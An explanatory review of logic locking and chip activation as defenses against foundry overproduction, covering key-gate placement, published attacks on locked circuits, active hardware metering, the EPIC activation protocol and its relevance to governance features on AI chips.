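# Logic locking and chip activation as defenses against foundry overproduction

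## How a foundry could ship chips nobody ordered

A company that designs computer chips often owns no factory, so it sends its design files to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The foundry can use those files to make more chips than the designer ordered. Making the surplus and then keeping or selling it is called overproduction. Designers try to control how many working copies exist through logic locking and chip activation. Logic locking makes the circuit depend on a secret key, a string of bits, without which the chip computes incorrectly. Activation schemes let the designer switch on each chip separately.

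Most chip designers have little choice but to trust a foundry. *Hardware Metering* (Koushanfar) put the price of a modern factory at more than $3 billion, and the newest ones now cost several times that. *Keynote* (Chakraborty, Jayasankaran and colleagues, 2019) counted about 1,350 chip companies without a factory, including Qualcomm and Broadcom.

### From design files to a finished chip

A digital chip is a very large network of logic gates, small circuits that each compute one elementary function. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The designer's engineers describe what the chip should do, usually combining their own work with blocks licensed from other firms. Software turns this description into a netlist, the list of gates and the wires between them, and then turns the netlist into a layout, which specifies the exact shapes on every layer of the chip.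 According to *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020), the layout then goes to the foundry, the manufactured chips go to a facility for testing and packaging, and the finished product returns to the designer for sale.

At the foundry, the layout becomes a set of masks, patterned plates used to print the chip layer by layer onto a silicon disc called a wafer. Each wafer holds many copies of the chip, called dies. A test house feeds input patterns to every die and compares the outputs with the correct answers. Dies that fail are scrapped, and a packaging plant cuts up the wafer and mounts the good ones in cases.

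By the end of this process, the designer holds very little that others lack. The foundry has the layout, from which it can extract the whole netlist, as Chakraborty and colleagues point out. It also keeps the masks on its premises, although the designer pays for them. The foundry and the packaging plant receive all the test patterns and correct responses, according to *Hardware Metering*, a set of university lecture slides (Tehranipoor, 2018). A customer has only the finished chip, and would have to strip it layer by layer and photograph each layer to recover the netlist. But the foundry can buy a finished chip too, and use it as what researchers call an oracle, a working, unlocked chip that gives an attacker the correct output for any input. Research on logic locking usually assumes that the attacker has both an oracle and the netlist of the locked circuit, which is a modest assumption for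 a foundry when the designer sells its chips on the open market.

### Why surplus chips are cheap and hard to count

Design and masks are one-time costs. Once these are paid, Koushanfar writes, the foundry can reproduce the chips with "a negligible overhead". The overhead is negligible compared with what the designer has spent, but the foundry still uses wafers and machine time. On the most advanced production lines, that time is valuable because other customers would pay for it.

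The designer also has difficulty checking how many working chips the foundry made. Some dies on every wafer are defective, and the share that passes the tests is called the yield. Suppose a designer orders 3,600 good chips, and the foundry runs 100 wafers with 60 dies each. If the true yield is 70 percent, 4,200 dies work. If the foundry reports a yield of 60 percent, it can deliver the 3,600 chips and keep the other 600 without the paperwork looking unusual.

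Whether the owner of a design can verify the yield depends largely on the contract, so Tehranipoor's slides go a little too far in saying that the owner has no way to do so. A designer who buys whole wafers and sends them to a test house of its own choosing no longer relies on the foundry for the number of good dies on those wafers. The foundry could still run extra wafers, and the test house could misreport its results. But surplus chips have to be tested and packaged before anyone can sell them as reliable products, and each additional company involved would have to take part in the scheme or ignore it.

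Serial numbers do not reliably expose surplus chips, because a foundry can write the same number into two chips and, as Tehranipoor notes, anyone is unlikely to come across both copies among millions of chips. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a better identifier. It is a circuit whose output depends on tiny random differences between transistors, so two chips made from the same masks give different values, and the foundry cannot choose either one. A designer can record the values of every chip it knows about, but it can identify a surplus chip only by obtaining it and finding no match in those records. The surplus chip still works as well as any other, so the designer has reason to want a lock as well as an identifier.

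### Four wrongs that need different defenses

Papers on logic locking tend to list piracy, overproduction, counterfeiting and reverse engineering together, which makes it easy to assume that a defense against one also stops the others. For a designer worried about its foundry, the useful distinction is between overproduction, altered masks, design theft and diversion.

Overproduction, in the strict sense, means that the foundry makes extra chips with the designer's unchanged masks, so a surplus chip is the same as an ordered one, including any lock. A defense can therefore work by making every chip depend on something only the designer can supply, such as an activation code that unlocks one particular chip.

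A foundry that alters the masks can remove the lock, disable some other function, or add a hidden circuit. Activation codes don't help if the circuit that checks them is gone. To detect such changes, the designer has to examine the silicon or run tests that would reveal them. A correct chip count doesn't rule out tampering, because the foundry can also use altered masks for the chips the designer ordered.

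Design theft means copying the layout or netlist to make all or part of the chip elsewhere. Guin, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits*, call the result a clone, made either by reverse engineering a finished chip or by obtaining the design files illegally. Because the thief needs new masks anyway, they can leave out any part of the design that gets in the way. Against design theft, the designer hopes to hide what the circuit does, so that the stolen files are not enough to rebuild it.

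Diversion occurs when chips that the designer ordered, counted and activated reach a buyer who should not have them. The chips are already unlocked by then, but a record of who owns each one could help. So could a usage license, a signed permission that the chip must keep receiving in order to run.

Guin and colleagues put defective and out-of-specification chips in a separate category from overproduced ones, since people steal them or knowingly sell them. But if a foundry hides surplus chips by reporting good dies as bad, this is overproduction for the designer's purposes.

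### What would make an AI chip ungoverned

Some proposals for regulating AI rely on governance features, which are functions built into a chip that enforce or report compliance with rules on its use. An ungoverned AI chip is a working chip that is missing from the records, or whose governance features are missing or disabled.

Overproduction yields an unrecorded chip with its features intact, and how much that matters depends on the feature. A surplus chip that needs a new license from the designer every month will stop working when none arrives, as any other chip would. A feature that only responds to an inspector's queries is useless on a surplus chip, because no inspector knows the chip exists.

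Altered masks can produce a chip that appears in every register but has a governance feature that doesn't work. If the foundry also overproduces from those masks, the extra chips are unregistered too. Design theft could also produce unregistered chips without working governance features, but it would require a second factory able to make the chip and probably a good deal of redesign, since engineers fit a layout to one foundry's process. Diversion alone leaves a chip on record with its features working, though the new owner has plenty of time to attack them.

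### How often foundries overproduce

Evidence of overproduction is limited. The most useful count is in the *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2010) by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which surveyed 387 companies and military organizations about counterfeit electronics between 2005 and 2008. Reported incidents rose from 3,868 in 2005 to an estimated 9,356 in 2008. The questionnaire listed "unauthorized overrun" among nine types of counterfeit, but so few respondents reported it that the Bureau left it out of its charts. Most of the counterfeit microchips were used parts falsely marked as a higher grade, or fakes that did not work. Guin and colleagues similarly report that recycled and re-marked parts made up more than 80 percent of incidents.

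This is only weak evidence that overproduction is rare. In the same survey, 78 percent of component makers said that counterfeits were not difficult to identify, mostly because of errors in markings, codes and labels. A surplus chip made from the genuine masks need not have any such errors, so people who rely on them to spot counterfeits can miss it. The survey also found that 41 percent of microchip makers had tightened their contract manufacturers' obligations on the disposal of substandard parts, defective parts and overruns. These companies evidently thought the risk serious enough to address in their contracts, but this doesn't show that they had caught anyone overproducing.

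Much larger figures circulate in the research literature, but they cover counterfeiting in general and don't measure how many chips foundries make without their customers' knowledge. Guin and colleagues cite a figure of $100 billion a year for the revenue that legitimate electronics companies lose to counterfeiting, and also an estimate that counterfeits make up about 1 percent of semiconductor sales. World chip sales were then around $300 billion a year, so the second figure comes to roughly $3 billion. Forte and Chakraborty (2018), in *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits*, put the supply chain's estimated risk from counterfeit electronics at $169 billion a year. Venugopalan, Kolhe and colleagues, in *Quantifying Security and Overheads for Obfuscation of Integrated Circuits*, list unauthorized overproduction among the industry's concerns, but the source they cite for the harm is a trade association's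 white paper on counterfeit semiconductors in general.

Publicly documented cases of a contract foundry overproducing a customer's chip are hard to find, and the nearest ones are only partly relevant. In December 2009, the engineer Bunnie Huang was in China overseeing production of a small consumer device, the Chumby One, when the factory reported a bad batch. The faulty devices all contained Kingston memory cards from a single lot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bad memory card?* (2010). *On MicroSD Problems*, on Huang's blog Bunnie Studios, describes a card from the irregular batch with the serial number 2,400, when a normal card had a number above 2.6 billion. Huang took such low numbers as a sign of a "ghost shift", in which a rogue worker runs the machines at night, off the books, often with material that was due to be scrapped. His suspicion is reasonable, but the investigation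 was never conclusive, according to Gizmodo's *Even Kingston Knocks Off Kingston microSD Cards?*, and it concerned memory cards, not a foundry making wafers from a customer's masks.

A more recent case, at the Dutch company Nexperia, involved no secrecy. Nexperia makes transistors and other simple components. It produced wafers in Hamburg and shipped them to its own plant in Dongguan, China, for packaging, according to eWEEK's *Nexperia’s Supply Chain Crisis Deepens as It Presses China Unit to Talk*. In autumn 2025, the Dutch government intervened in the company, and a dispute followed between headquarters and the Chinese unit. A notice on Nexperia's *Bipolar transistors* page warned that headquarters could not guarantee the authenticity of products delivered from the Chinese plant as of October 13. Headquarters stopped sending wafers. The Chinese unit replied that it had found new wafer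 suppliers and would keep delivering, according to *Nexperia's China unit pledges stable chip supply despite Dutch headwinds* (2025), a report on the website of CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body. The Dongguan plant was a subsidiary, not a contractor, and the case doesn't prove overproduction, but it does show that a plant can keep shipping products under a company's name after the company can no longer vouch for them.

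A large foundry such as TSMC has little commercial reason to overproduce. It depends on the trust of customers who compete with one another, and a few thousand stolen chips could hardly make up for the contracts it would lose if caught. Many people in the industry would therefore call the worry misplaced, at least for the big foundries. The standard reply is that many smaller foundries take on low-volume and prototype work and have less to lose, and that a dishonest employee does not bear the company's losses. Guin and colleagues accordingly define overproduction in terms of unauthorized actors at a foundry, assembly plant or test site, whatever the company's policy.

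The point about small foundries hardly applies to the most advanced AI chips, because only a handful of companies can make them. Rogue staff are also less of a threat there than in a memory-card factory. An advanced wafer takes months to pass through hundreds of steps, so an insider couldn't run secret wafers overnight and would find it easier to misreport finished dies. The reputation argument also doesn't cover a foundry whose management changes hands or whose government orders it to produce chips. Whoever is then in control may already have decided to accept losing foreign customers.

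## Locking a circuit with key gates

In 2008, Jarrod Roy, Farinaz Koushanfar and Igor Markov proposed EPIC ("Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits"), a scheme that makes surplus chips built from the designer's own masks worthless by preventing them from working. The designer builds a lock into the netlist before sending the layout to the foundry, and withholds the bits that open it, called the internal key. Other papers call this technique logic encryption or logic obfuscation. EPIC also includes a protocol for delivering the key to each chip, but the lock itself is a small addition to ordinary logic.

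### How a key gate works

The designer cuts selected wires inside the circuit and inserts a key gate at each cut. Each gate has two inputs, the signal from the cut wire and one bit of the key. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its inputs differ, so it passes the signal unchanged if the key bit is 0 and inverts it if the key bit is 1. An XNOR gate does the reverse.

The original circuit outputs f(x) on input x, and the locked circuit outputs g(x, k) when it holds key k. The designer wants exactly one key k* such that g(x, k*) = f(x) for every x, so every other key must give a wrong output for at least one input. Careless placement of key gates can break this condition. For instance, two XOR key gates in a row on the same wire cancel each other when both key bits are 1, so the keys 00 and 11 both work. Venugopalan and colleagues describe a placement method that detects and avoids such runs.

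A circuit with three inputs is enough to show the lock at work. The original computes y = (a AND b) OR c. The designer puts an XOR gate with key bit k1 on the output of the AND gate, and an XNOR gate with key bit k2 on the wire from c. The locked circuit then computes

y = ((a AND b) XOR k1) OR (c XNOR k2).

| a b c | Original | k1=0, k2=0 | k1=0, k2=1 | k1=1, k2=0 | k1=1, k2=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
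| 0 0 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong outputs | | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Only the key k1 = 0, k2 = 1 matches the original in all eight rows. The other three keys still give the correct output for some inputs, and two of them do so for half.

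In the lock as drawn, the foundry can see which key gates are XOR and which are XNOR, and can read the key from them. To hide the key, designers add an inverter next to some key gates and flip the corresponding key bits, since an XOR gate followed by an inverter behaves like an XNOR gate. Design software then merges the inverters into the surrounding logic. Karri, Sinanoglu and Rajendran argue in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Logic Encryption* (2014) that an attacker cannot tell these inverters from those in the original design. Karn, Mankali and colleagues are less confident. In *Revisiting Logic Encryption* (2025), they point out that the software makes predictable changes close to each key gate, which machine-learning attacks have exploited.

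### Why a long key can still be weak

A 64-bit key has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values. An attacker who tests a billion keys per second would need nearly 600 years to try them all. The search is much faster if the attacker can guess parts of the key separately. Suppose 32 of the bits affect only one output of the circuit and the other 32 affect only another. Searching each half on its own takes 2^32 + 2^32 = 2^33 trials instead of 2^64, or about nine seconds at the same rate.

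The effective key length expresses this as a single number. If a key splits into m groups of n1, n2, …, nm bits that an attacker can test separately, its effective length is

log2(2^n1 + 2^n2 + … + 2^nm).

The divided 64-bit key has an effective length of 33 bits. A 128-bit key whose bits can all be tested one at a time has an effective length of only 8 bits, because 128 × 2 = 2^8.

Roy and colleagues recommended keys of at least 64 bits. That now looks like a bare minimum even for a key with no such divisions, since a million machines, each testing a billion keys per second, could try every 64-bit key in about five hours.

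EPIC's random placement of key gates often fell far short of this. *Security analysis of logic obfuscation* (Rajendran, Pino and colleagues, 2012) showed that, with random placement, an attacker could recover the key in time proportional to the number of key bits. The attacker looks for an input that carries one key bit to an output regardless of the other key bits. In a three-bit example from Chakraborty and colleagues, setting all the inputs to 0 makes the output equal to the third key bit, so the attacker applies that input to an unlocked chip and reads the bit. Once the attacker knows this bit, they can find the others in the same way.

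An attacker may still be able to recover bits that resist this treatment by working on them in small groups. Each output depends only on the gates that feed it, so if only 20 key bits lie among those gates, the attacker can try every combination in about a million trials.

### Where to put the key gates

A wrong key should also cause frequent errors, because a foundry might still sell overproduced chips that rarely make mistakes. Output corruption is the share of inputs for which a wrong key gives a wrong output. In the example above, it is 75 percent for one wrong key and 50 percent for the other two. *Toward Efficient Evaluation of Logic Encryption Schemes* (2019) uses a total over all inputs and all keys, which in the example is 14 wrong outputs out of 32. For circuits with many outputs, researchers often report the Hamming distance instead, which is the share of output bits that differ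 from the correct ones.

Random placement tends to give low corruption, since gates further along can block a wrong signal, and two wrong signals can cancel out. Test engineers face the same problem when they look for manufacturing defects. They model a defect as a wire stuck at 0 or stuck at 1, and search for inputs that make the fault visible at an output. Karri, Sinanoglu and Rajendran turned this method into a rule for placing key gates. They apply 1,000 random inputs to the circuit and give each wire a score:

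fault impact = P0 × O0 + P1 × O1.

P0 is the number of inputs that reveal a stuck-at-0 fault on the wire, and O0 is the total number of output bits the fault changes. P1 and O1 are the same counts for a stuck-at-1 fault. The program puts a key gate on the highest-scoring wire and sets it to a random wrong key bit. It then scores all the wires again, so that later choices account for signals cancelling each other. Even in C17, a benchmark circuit with only a few gates, the wires' scores ranged from 10,946 to 157,279.

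On a larger benchmark, C7552, 126 randomly placed XOR gates changed 20 percent of the output bits, while 55 gates placed by fault analysis changed 50 percent. The method did less well on control circuits from the OpenSPARC processor, where 100 or more gates changed between 38 and 49 percent of the output bits. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026) still uses fault analysis, ranking internal wires by injecting both kinds of fault in each.

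The target is 50 percent rather than 100 because an attacker who knew that every output bit was wrong could invert them all. If Q of N output bits are wrong, the number of ways to choose which ones is largest when Q is half of N. This reasoning applies to an attacker who has only a locked chip and is trying to correct its outputs. It is less relevant to one who also has an unlocked chip and can easily rule out a key that gives many wrong outputs. An average of 50 percent also doesn't guarantee that a wrong key corrupts the output for every input. *Encrypt Flip-Flop* (2018), which tested 128-bit keys in a different locking scheme, found inputs in every benchmark for which a wrong key left the output entirely correct.

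Fault analysis also doesn't stop an attacker from reading key bits one at a time. To prevent this, Rajendran and colleagues proposed placing key gates so that they interfere, with neither bit visible at an output unless the attacker knows the other. The two key gates in the small example circuit already interfere because they meet at an OR gate, which passes one signal through only when the other is 0. Yet an attacker with an unlocked chip needs just one test to find the key, because only the correct key gives 0 for the input 000. Interference forces the attacker to consider the bits together but doesn't guarantee that this is hard, a weakness the SAT attack later exploited.

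Finding interfering positions can also take a lot of computation. Venugopalan and colleagues needed 14 days to map the interference in a 5,000-gate circuit, and had not finished mapping it in two other circuits after 20 days. On the 5,000-gate circuit, fault-analysis placement took about five hours and random placement took less than a minute. Since a large AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, a designer could realistically use the slower methods only on selected blocks.

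### Multiplexers, lookup tables and reconfigurable blocks

A multiplexer can serve as a key gate instead of an XOR gate. It passes on one of two input signals, and the key bit decides which. The designer connects one input to the original wire and the other to a decoy wire from elsewhere in the circuit. Since the original wire can go to either input, the type of gate does not reveal the correct key bit.

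A wrong choice has no effect when the two wires carry the same value, which weakens the lock. Karri, Sinanoglu and Rajendran therefore choose decoys that are likely to differ from the original wire. They also reject any decoy that would create a feedback loop, because loops are rare in ordinary logic and would reveal it. Even so, 102 well-placed multiplexers in C7552 changed only 38 percent of output bits.

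With XOR gates and multiplexers, the foundry still receives all of the original logic. Lookup tables can withhold part of it. A lookup table is a small memory that stores an output for every combination of its inputs, so a table with two inputs holds four bits and can implement any of 16 different gates. In *Preventing IC Piracy Using Reconfigurable Logic Barriers* (2010), Baumgarten, Tyagi and Zambreno replaced gates with lookup tables and used the tables' contents as the key. They chose the gates so that every path from an input to an output crossed a table. This required replacing an average of 8.08 percent of the gates, and incorrect table contents made about half of the output bits wrong.

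They also simulated an attacker who adjusted one table at a time and kept whichever setting made the most outputs correct. This attacker got about 90 percent of outputs right when the designer had chosen tables only for their influence on the outputs, but did far worse when the designer gave about equal weight to influence and to closeness to the middle of the circuit. Choosing by position alone let the attacker learn more than the equal weighting did.

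A designer can go further and move whole blocks into an embedded FPGA, a grid of tiles containing lookup tables and programmable connections. The foundry makes the empty grid, and the configuration file that turns it into a working block is the key. In *ARIANNA*, Collini, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) automate the choice of blocks and the design of the grid. They tested a range of grids against an attack that uses a working chip as an oracle, with a 48-hour limit. The attack broke every grid of 4 by 4 tiles and some of 5 by 5, but none of 6 by 6. They treat the largest size as safe from this attack, which seems optimistic because a foundry could run it for months.

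### What the lock costs

Key gates take up area, use power, and can slow the chip down. The slowest path through the logic limits the clock speed, so adding a key gate to that path slows the chip, while adding one elsewhere may not.

A modest number of key gates adds little overhead to a large circuit. The Air Force Research Laboratory report found that placing key gates by fault analysis added less than 5 percent to area, delay and power in circuits of more than 3,000 gates, but the overhead was very high in those with fewer than 2,000. The report proposes locking only a processor's controllers, which it estimates make up about 1 percent of the design, so the overhead for the whole chip would be negligible. But a thief would then have to redesign only that small part.

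Heavier locking can slow a circuit considerably. Karn and colleagues compared several schemes, including their own, on 13 benchmark circuits, using about one key bit for every four gates in the larger ones. A multiplexer scheme increased delay by 471.63 percent on average, because so many paths ran through one key gate after another. It also had the largest area and power overheads, at 2.41 and 2.80 times those of their own scheme, compared with 1.78 and 2.06 times for XOR-type gates and 1.85 and 1.87 times for lookup tables. Lookup tables had the lowest delay of all the schemes. Few designers would accept a chip several times slower, though most would need fewer key bits than these tests used.

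Embedded FPGAs add more overhead than other forms of locking, according to Collini and colleagues. The group reduced this overhead by a factor of up to 3.3 by fitting the FPGA's grid to the block it had to hold. In two of their seven test designs, however, the overhead rose because the program chose larger blocks to hide.

### Why locked chips fail factory tests

A locked chip produces wrong outputs, so a test house would reject it even if it had no manufacturing defects. EPIC therefore requires the chip to be unlocked before testing, most likely at the foundry, which is the party the lock is meant to restrain.

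Plaza and Markov showed in *Protecting Integrated Circuits from Piracy with Test-aware Logic Locking* that an attacker can use test data to recover the key without an unlocked chip. Their attack starts with a random key and simulates the locked circuit on the test inputs. It flips one key bit at a time and keeps the change if more output bits then match the expected responses. If no flip improves the match, it starts again from another random key. The attacker needs only the netlist and the test data, and a foundry may well have both.

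They tried this attack four times on each of ten circuits with randomly placed XOR gates. It found every 32-bit key in every run. With 64-bit keys it succeeded at least once on nine of the ten circuits, and with 128-bit keys on four. In the largest circuit, which had 26,717 gates, it found the 64-bit key after an average of 2,247 guesses. An attacker could therefore almost immediately find a key of the length that EPIC's designers recommended, because partly correct keys gave partly correct outputs. A foundry would still need a way to enter the key, since EPIC accepts it only in encrypted form. Plaza and Markov note that entering the bare key would require a small change to the masks.

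Their remedy is a lock that has no effect during the test. The designer uses multiplexers as key gates and picks each decoy signal to equal the original signal for every test input but differ for some other inputs. A defect-free chip then gives the same test responses with any key. The foundry can therefore find defective chips without the key, and the test responses no longer guide a search for it. The designer can unlock the good chips elsewhere.

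Adding 64 of these locks made a 383-gate circuit 33 percent larger, but a 26,717-gate circuit only 0.48 percent larger. The tests caught almost the same share of faults as before. Diagnosing a faulty chip became a little harder, because in most circuits only about 90 percent of faults produced the same response as in an unlocked chip. Repeating the tests with several random keys removed most of this difference.

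The method requires the designer to know the test inputs in advance, but engineers often revise these inputs as they learn which defects a production line tends to cause. Plaza and Markov suggest choosing decoys that match the original signals over a very large set of inputs, from which the foundry can later pick its test inputs. The method also doesn't prevent attacks that use an unlocked chip, since anyone who has one can compare outputs on inputs outside the test set.

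## Activating each chip separately

Plaza and Markov's method lets a foundry test chips while they are locked, but the designer must still unlock the good ones. The foundry prints every chip from the same masks, so the key gates are identical and one internal key unlocks them all. If the designer gives the foundry this key to unlock one chip, the foundry can use it on every other chip, including those the designer didn't order.

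To count chips, the designer needs an activation code that works in only one chip. Each chip must therefore hold a unique value that the foundry cannot choose or copy into another chip. Researchers call methods for tracking individual chips hardware metering. Koushanfar's survey *Hardware Metering* distinguishes passive metering, which only identifies chips, from active metering, which also keeps each chip locked until the designer sends its code.

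In passive metering, inspectors look for chips that should not exist. Suppose a designer orders 10,000 chips with different identifiers, and the foundry makes two chips with each identifier, 20,000 in all. If inspectors draw n chips at random, the chance that they find no duplicate is

(1 − 1/19,999) × (1 − 2/19,998) × … × (1 − (n − 1)/(20,000 − (n − 1))).

A sample of about 300 chips gives a 90 percent chance of finding a duplicate. That sample is small, but it would have to come from all the chips in use, and a foundry would probably sell its copies where nobody was likely to check. The calculation doesn't apply to PUFs, since the foundry can't duplicate their values.

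Checking chips over the internet would make the search easier, but buyers may object. Intel gave each Pentium III processor a serial number that websites could read. Privacy groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission in 1999, and Intel left the number out of its next generation of processors.

### A different starting point in every chip

*Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security* (Alkabani and Koushanfar, 2007) introduced the first active scheme, which puts the lock in the chip's control logic. This logic is a state machine. At each clock tick it is in one of a fixed number of states, and the current state and the inputs determine the next. Flip-flops, memory cells that hold one bit each, store the current state. A design with 100 states needs only seven flip-flops. With 30, there are more than a billion possible states, and the designer can use the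 extra ones as a lock.

When the chip powers up, a small identifying circuit, a type of PUF, sets the flip-flops. Each bit comes from a pair of connected gates that settle at 0 or 1 depending on tiny differences between their transistors. If all starting values are equally likely, the chance of starting in one of the 100 original states is less than one in ten million. The chip therefore almost always starts in an added state, where it does nothing useful.

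The foundry reads the flip-flops through the scan chain, the wiring that test equipment uses to read and set them, and sends the values to the designer. The designer has the state graph, which shows the inputs that move the chip from one state to another. The designer uses this graph to find a route from the chip's starting state to the reset state, where normal operation begins, and sends back the inputs for this route as the activation code. The foundry can store the code in the chip's permanent memory so that the chip repeats the route every time it powers up. The chip also needs error correction because a few bits of the identifying circuit may change with temperature or age.

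The starting values must be long enough that a surplus chip is unlikely to share one with an activated chip. A foundry that had received codes for a million chips could try them on its surplus. With 30-bit values, about one surplus chip in 1,000 would start in a state for which the foundry already had a code. With 64-bit values, about one in 18 trillion would. Alkabani and Koushanfar set the stricter condition that no two chips should share a starting value. For d chips with k-bit values, the chance of at least one match is roughly d²/2^(k+1) when the result is small. For 10,000 chips with 30-bit values, the chance is just under 5 percent.

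A foundry could also ignore the designer and feed random inputs to the chip, hoping to reach the reset state. To stop this, the designer adds black-hole states, which the chip cannot leave, whatever input it receives. The designer can keep the chip stuck even after a restart. Extra logic ensures that no chip starts in a black-hole state. The designer can also use these states to disable a chip that is already in use, for example by a command over the internet or when the chip detects too many wrong inputs.

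In simulations with 12 added flip-flops and no black holes, random inputs reached the reset state after about 80,000 guesses on average. With 15 flip-flops, this took about 600,000. With 15 flip-flops and one black hole, the attack never succeeded within the limit of a million guesses.

A foundry with automatic test equipment can easily make a million guesses, so the lock would have to be larger to resist guessing. Alkabani and Koushanfar calculate that 100 flip-flops would create about 10^30 states, far too many to search at random. But the foundry's netlist contains the logic that computes each next state, so the foundry can simulate the control logic and look for a route. Alkabani and Koushanfar reply that recovering the state graph of a large circuit is computationally intractable. This is only a partial defense, because the foundry needs just one route for each chip, not the whole graph.

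### A proof and its assumptions

Koushanfar (2012), in *Provably Secure Active IC Metering Techniques for Piracy Avoidance*, strengthened the case for the scheme's security with a version in which each step between added states requires its own passkey, 64 bits long in the experiments. Each step then resembles a login program that accepts one password and rejects everything else. Cryptographers had already proved that such a program can be obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that reading its code reveals no more than running it. Koushanfar treats the lock as a series of these password checks and concludes that obfuscating each one hides the whole route through the added states.

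The earlier proof holds in the random oracle model, an idealization in which every party can consult a perfectly random function. Koushanfar also assumes that the foundry has the netlist but not the state graph, and that changing the design would cost about as much as creating a new chip. The paper's most demanding condition is that the software that turns the state machine into gates "must be an obfuscating compiler". The experiments used ABC, a general-purpose tool for making circuits smaller and faster. If such a tool builds an ordinary comparison with a fixed 64-bit value, anyone who can read the gates can work out the value. The proof therefore supports an idealized version of the lock much better than it does the circuits in the experiments.

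Both versions have low overhead in large designs. In the 2007 tests, 15 extra flip-flops more than doubled the area of one very small circuit but added only 0.8 percent to the area of the largest and 1.3 percent to its power use. Only the smallest circuit became slower. The 2012 version, with 20 extra flip-flops, increased area by an average of 13 percent and power by 14.5 percent in the larger half of the test circuits, while delay rose by about 1 percent. Koushanfar also added this version to an H.264 video decoder, increasing its gate count by about 6.7 percent. Since control logic is a small part of a modern chip, the overhead for the whole chip would be much lower.

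### EPIC's activation messages

EPIC keeps the shared internal key but delivers it to each chip in encrypted form. It uses public-key cryptography, in which each party has a public key and a secret private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with a party's public key, but only that party can decrypt it, using its private key. The party can also sign a message with its private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

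Before sending the design to the foundry, the designer creates a pair of master keys and builds the public one into the circuit. It also chooses the internal key at random and places the key gates to match. Activation then has four steps:

1. The chip powers up and uses random physical noise to create a key pair of its own.
2. The foundry sends the chip's public key to the designer and signs the message with the foundry's own private key. It can add a serial number or the time.
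3. The designer encrypts the internal key with the chip's public key, then signs the result with the private master key. The signed result is the activation code.
4. The foundry enters the code. The chip checks the signature with the public master key, decrypts the internal key with its own private key, and passes the bits to the key gates.

The foundry carries every message, but if the protocol works as intended it never sees the internal key.

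| Key or code | Designer | Foundry | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private master key | Yes | No | No |
| Public master key | Yes | Yes, from the layout | Yes |
| Internal key | Yes | No | After activation |
| Chip's private key | No | No | Yes |
| Chip's public key | After step 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Activation code | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An activation code for one chip is useless in another, because the second chip has a different private key and can't decrypt it. The designer also learns of every activation. *Methods for Protecting Against Piracy of Integrated Circuits*, a patent application by Roy, Koushanfar and Markov (2010), points out that the designer could log serial numbers and restrict activation to certain parties, rates or times of day. However, every chip needs a circuit for public-key cryptography. Koushanfar (2012) calls this a high overhead for small chips, although it would matter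 little in a large processor.

### Why the designer must encrypt before signing

Maes, Schellekens and colleagues (2009) found that the protocol's security depends on the order of operations in step 3. If the designer signs the internal key and then encrypts the signed key, the signature covers only the internal key, which is the same for every chip. Anyone who obtains the signed key once can encrypt it with the public key of any other chip, and that chip will accept it as coming from the designer.

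A foundry could easily obtain the signed internal key. It could create a key pair on an ordinary computer and send the public key to the designer as if it came from a new chip. The designer would encrypt the signed internal key with this public key, and the foundry could decrypt it. From then on, the foundry could make a valid activation code for every chip it produced, while the designer's records showed only one activation.

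If the designer encrypts the internal key before signing it, the signature covers a message meant for one chip. The foundry can still use a false public key to learn the internal key, but it can't sign a new encrypted version for another chip without the private master key. It would have to alter the masks to enter the internal key directly.

*Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits* (Roy, Koushanfar and Markov, 2010) presents a revised version with the correct order. Plaza and Markov describe the original fault as an ambiguity that this version clarified, and Koushanfar writes in a survey that the revision fully addressed it. Markov and Koushanfar both helped design EPIC, so these assessments are not independent, but the repair is standard. Claim 16 of the patent application, filed the same year, still mentions encryption with both keys without specifying the order, so an engineer who worked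 from that claim alone could repeat the mistake.

### Scrambling the bus

Many chips have a bus, a shared set of wires that carries data between their main blocks. Roy, Koushanfar and Markov (2008), in *Protecting Bus-based Hardware IP by Secret Sharing*, proposed locking a chip by rearranging the bits on this bus. A network of switches shuffles them, and only the right key restores their order. For a bus of n wires, the key has n × log2(n) bits, or 24 bits for eight wires and 384 bits for 64. A processor that can't reach its memory has no commercial value, but engineers can still test it with carefully chosen commands.

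Each chip has its own scrambling key, which it and the designer compute by Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Both sides know a prime number p and another number g. The designer chooses a secret number a and sends the remainder of g^a after division by p. The chip chooses a random secret b and sends the remainder of g^b after the same division. Each side raises the number it receives to the power of its own secret and divides by p again, and both get the remainder of g^(ab).

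For example, if p = 23, g = 5, a = 6 and b = 15, the two messages are 8 and 19, and the shared result is 2. To find this result, an eavesdropper has to work out a or b from the messages, which is easy here but impractical when p is a well-chosen prime of 2,048 bits or more.

The chip computes the scrambling key from the shared number using a built-in function. The designer does the same calculation and sends the result to the foundry as the activation code.

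Diffie–Hellman exchange doesn't verify the identity of either side, and Roy, Koushanfar and Markov list this among the possible attacks. This is a serious weakness here because the foundry carries the messages. The foundry could choose its own secret number, pose as the designer, and agree on a key with the chip. It would also need the built-in function, which the scheme treats as the designer's secret, but the foundry can extract it from the layout.

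Maes and colleagues revised this scheme too. *Active IC Metering Protocol Security Revisited and Enhanced with Oblivious Transfer*, by Steffi Roy, Hashemi and colleagues, describes the revised version. The designer chooses the exponent *a* before sending out the design. The chip creates the exponent *b* when it first powers up and stores it in write-once memory. The designer and the chip exchange *g^a* and *g^b*, and both derive the scrambling key. One block of the chip scrambles its connection to the bus with this key, and unlocking gives the key to the other blocks.

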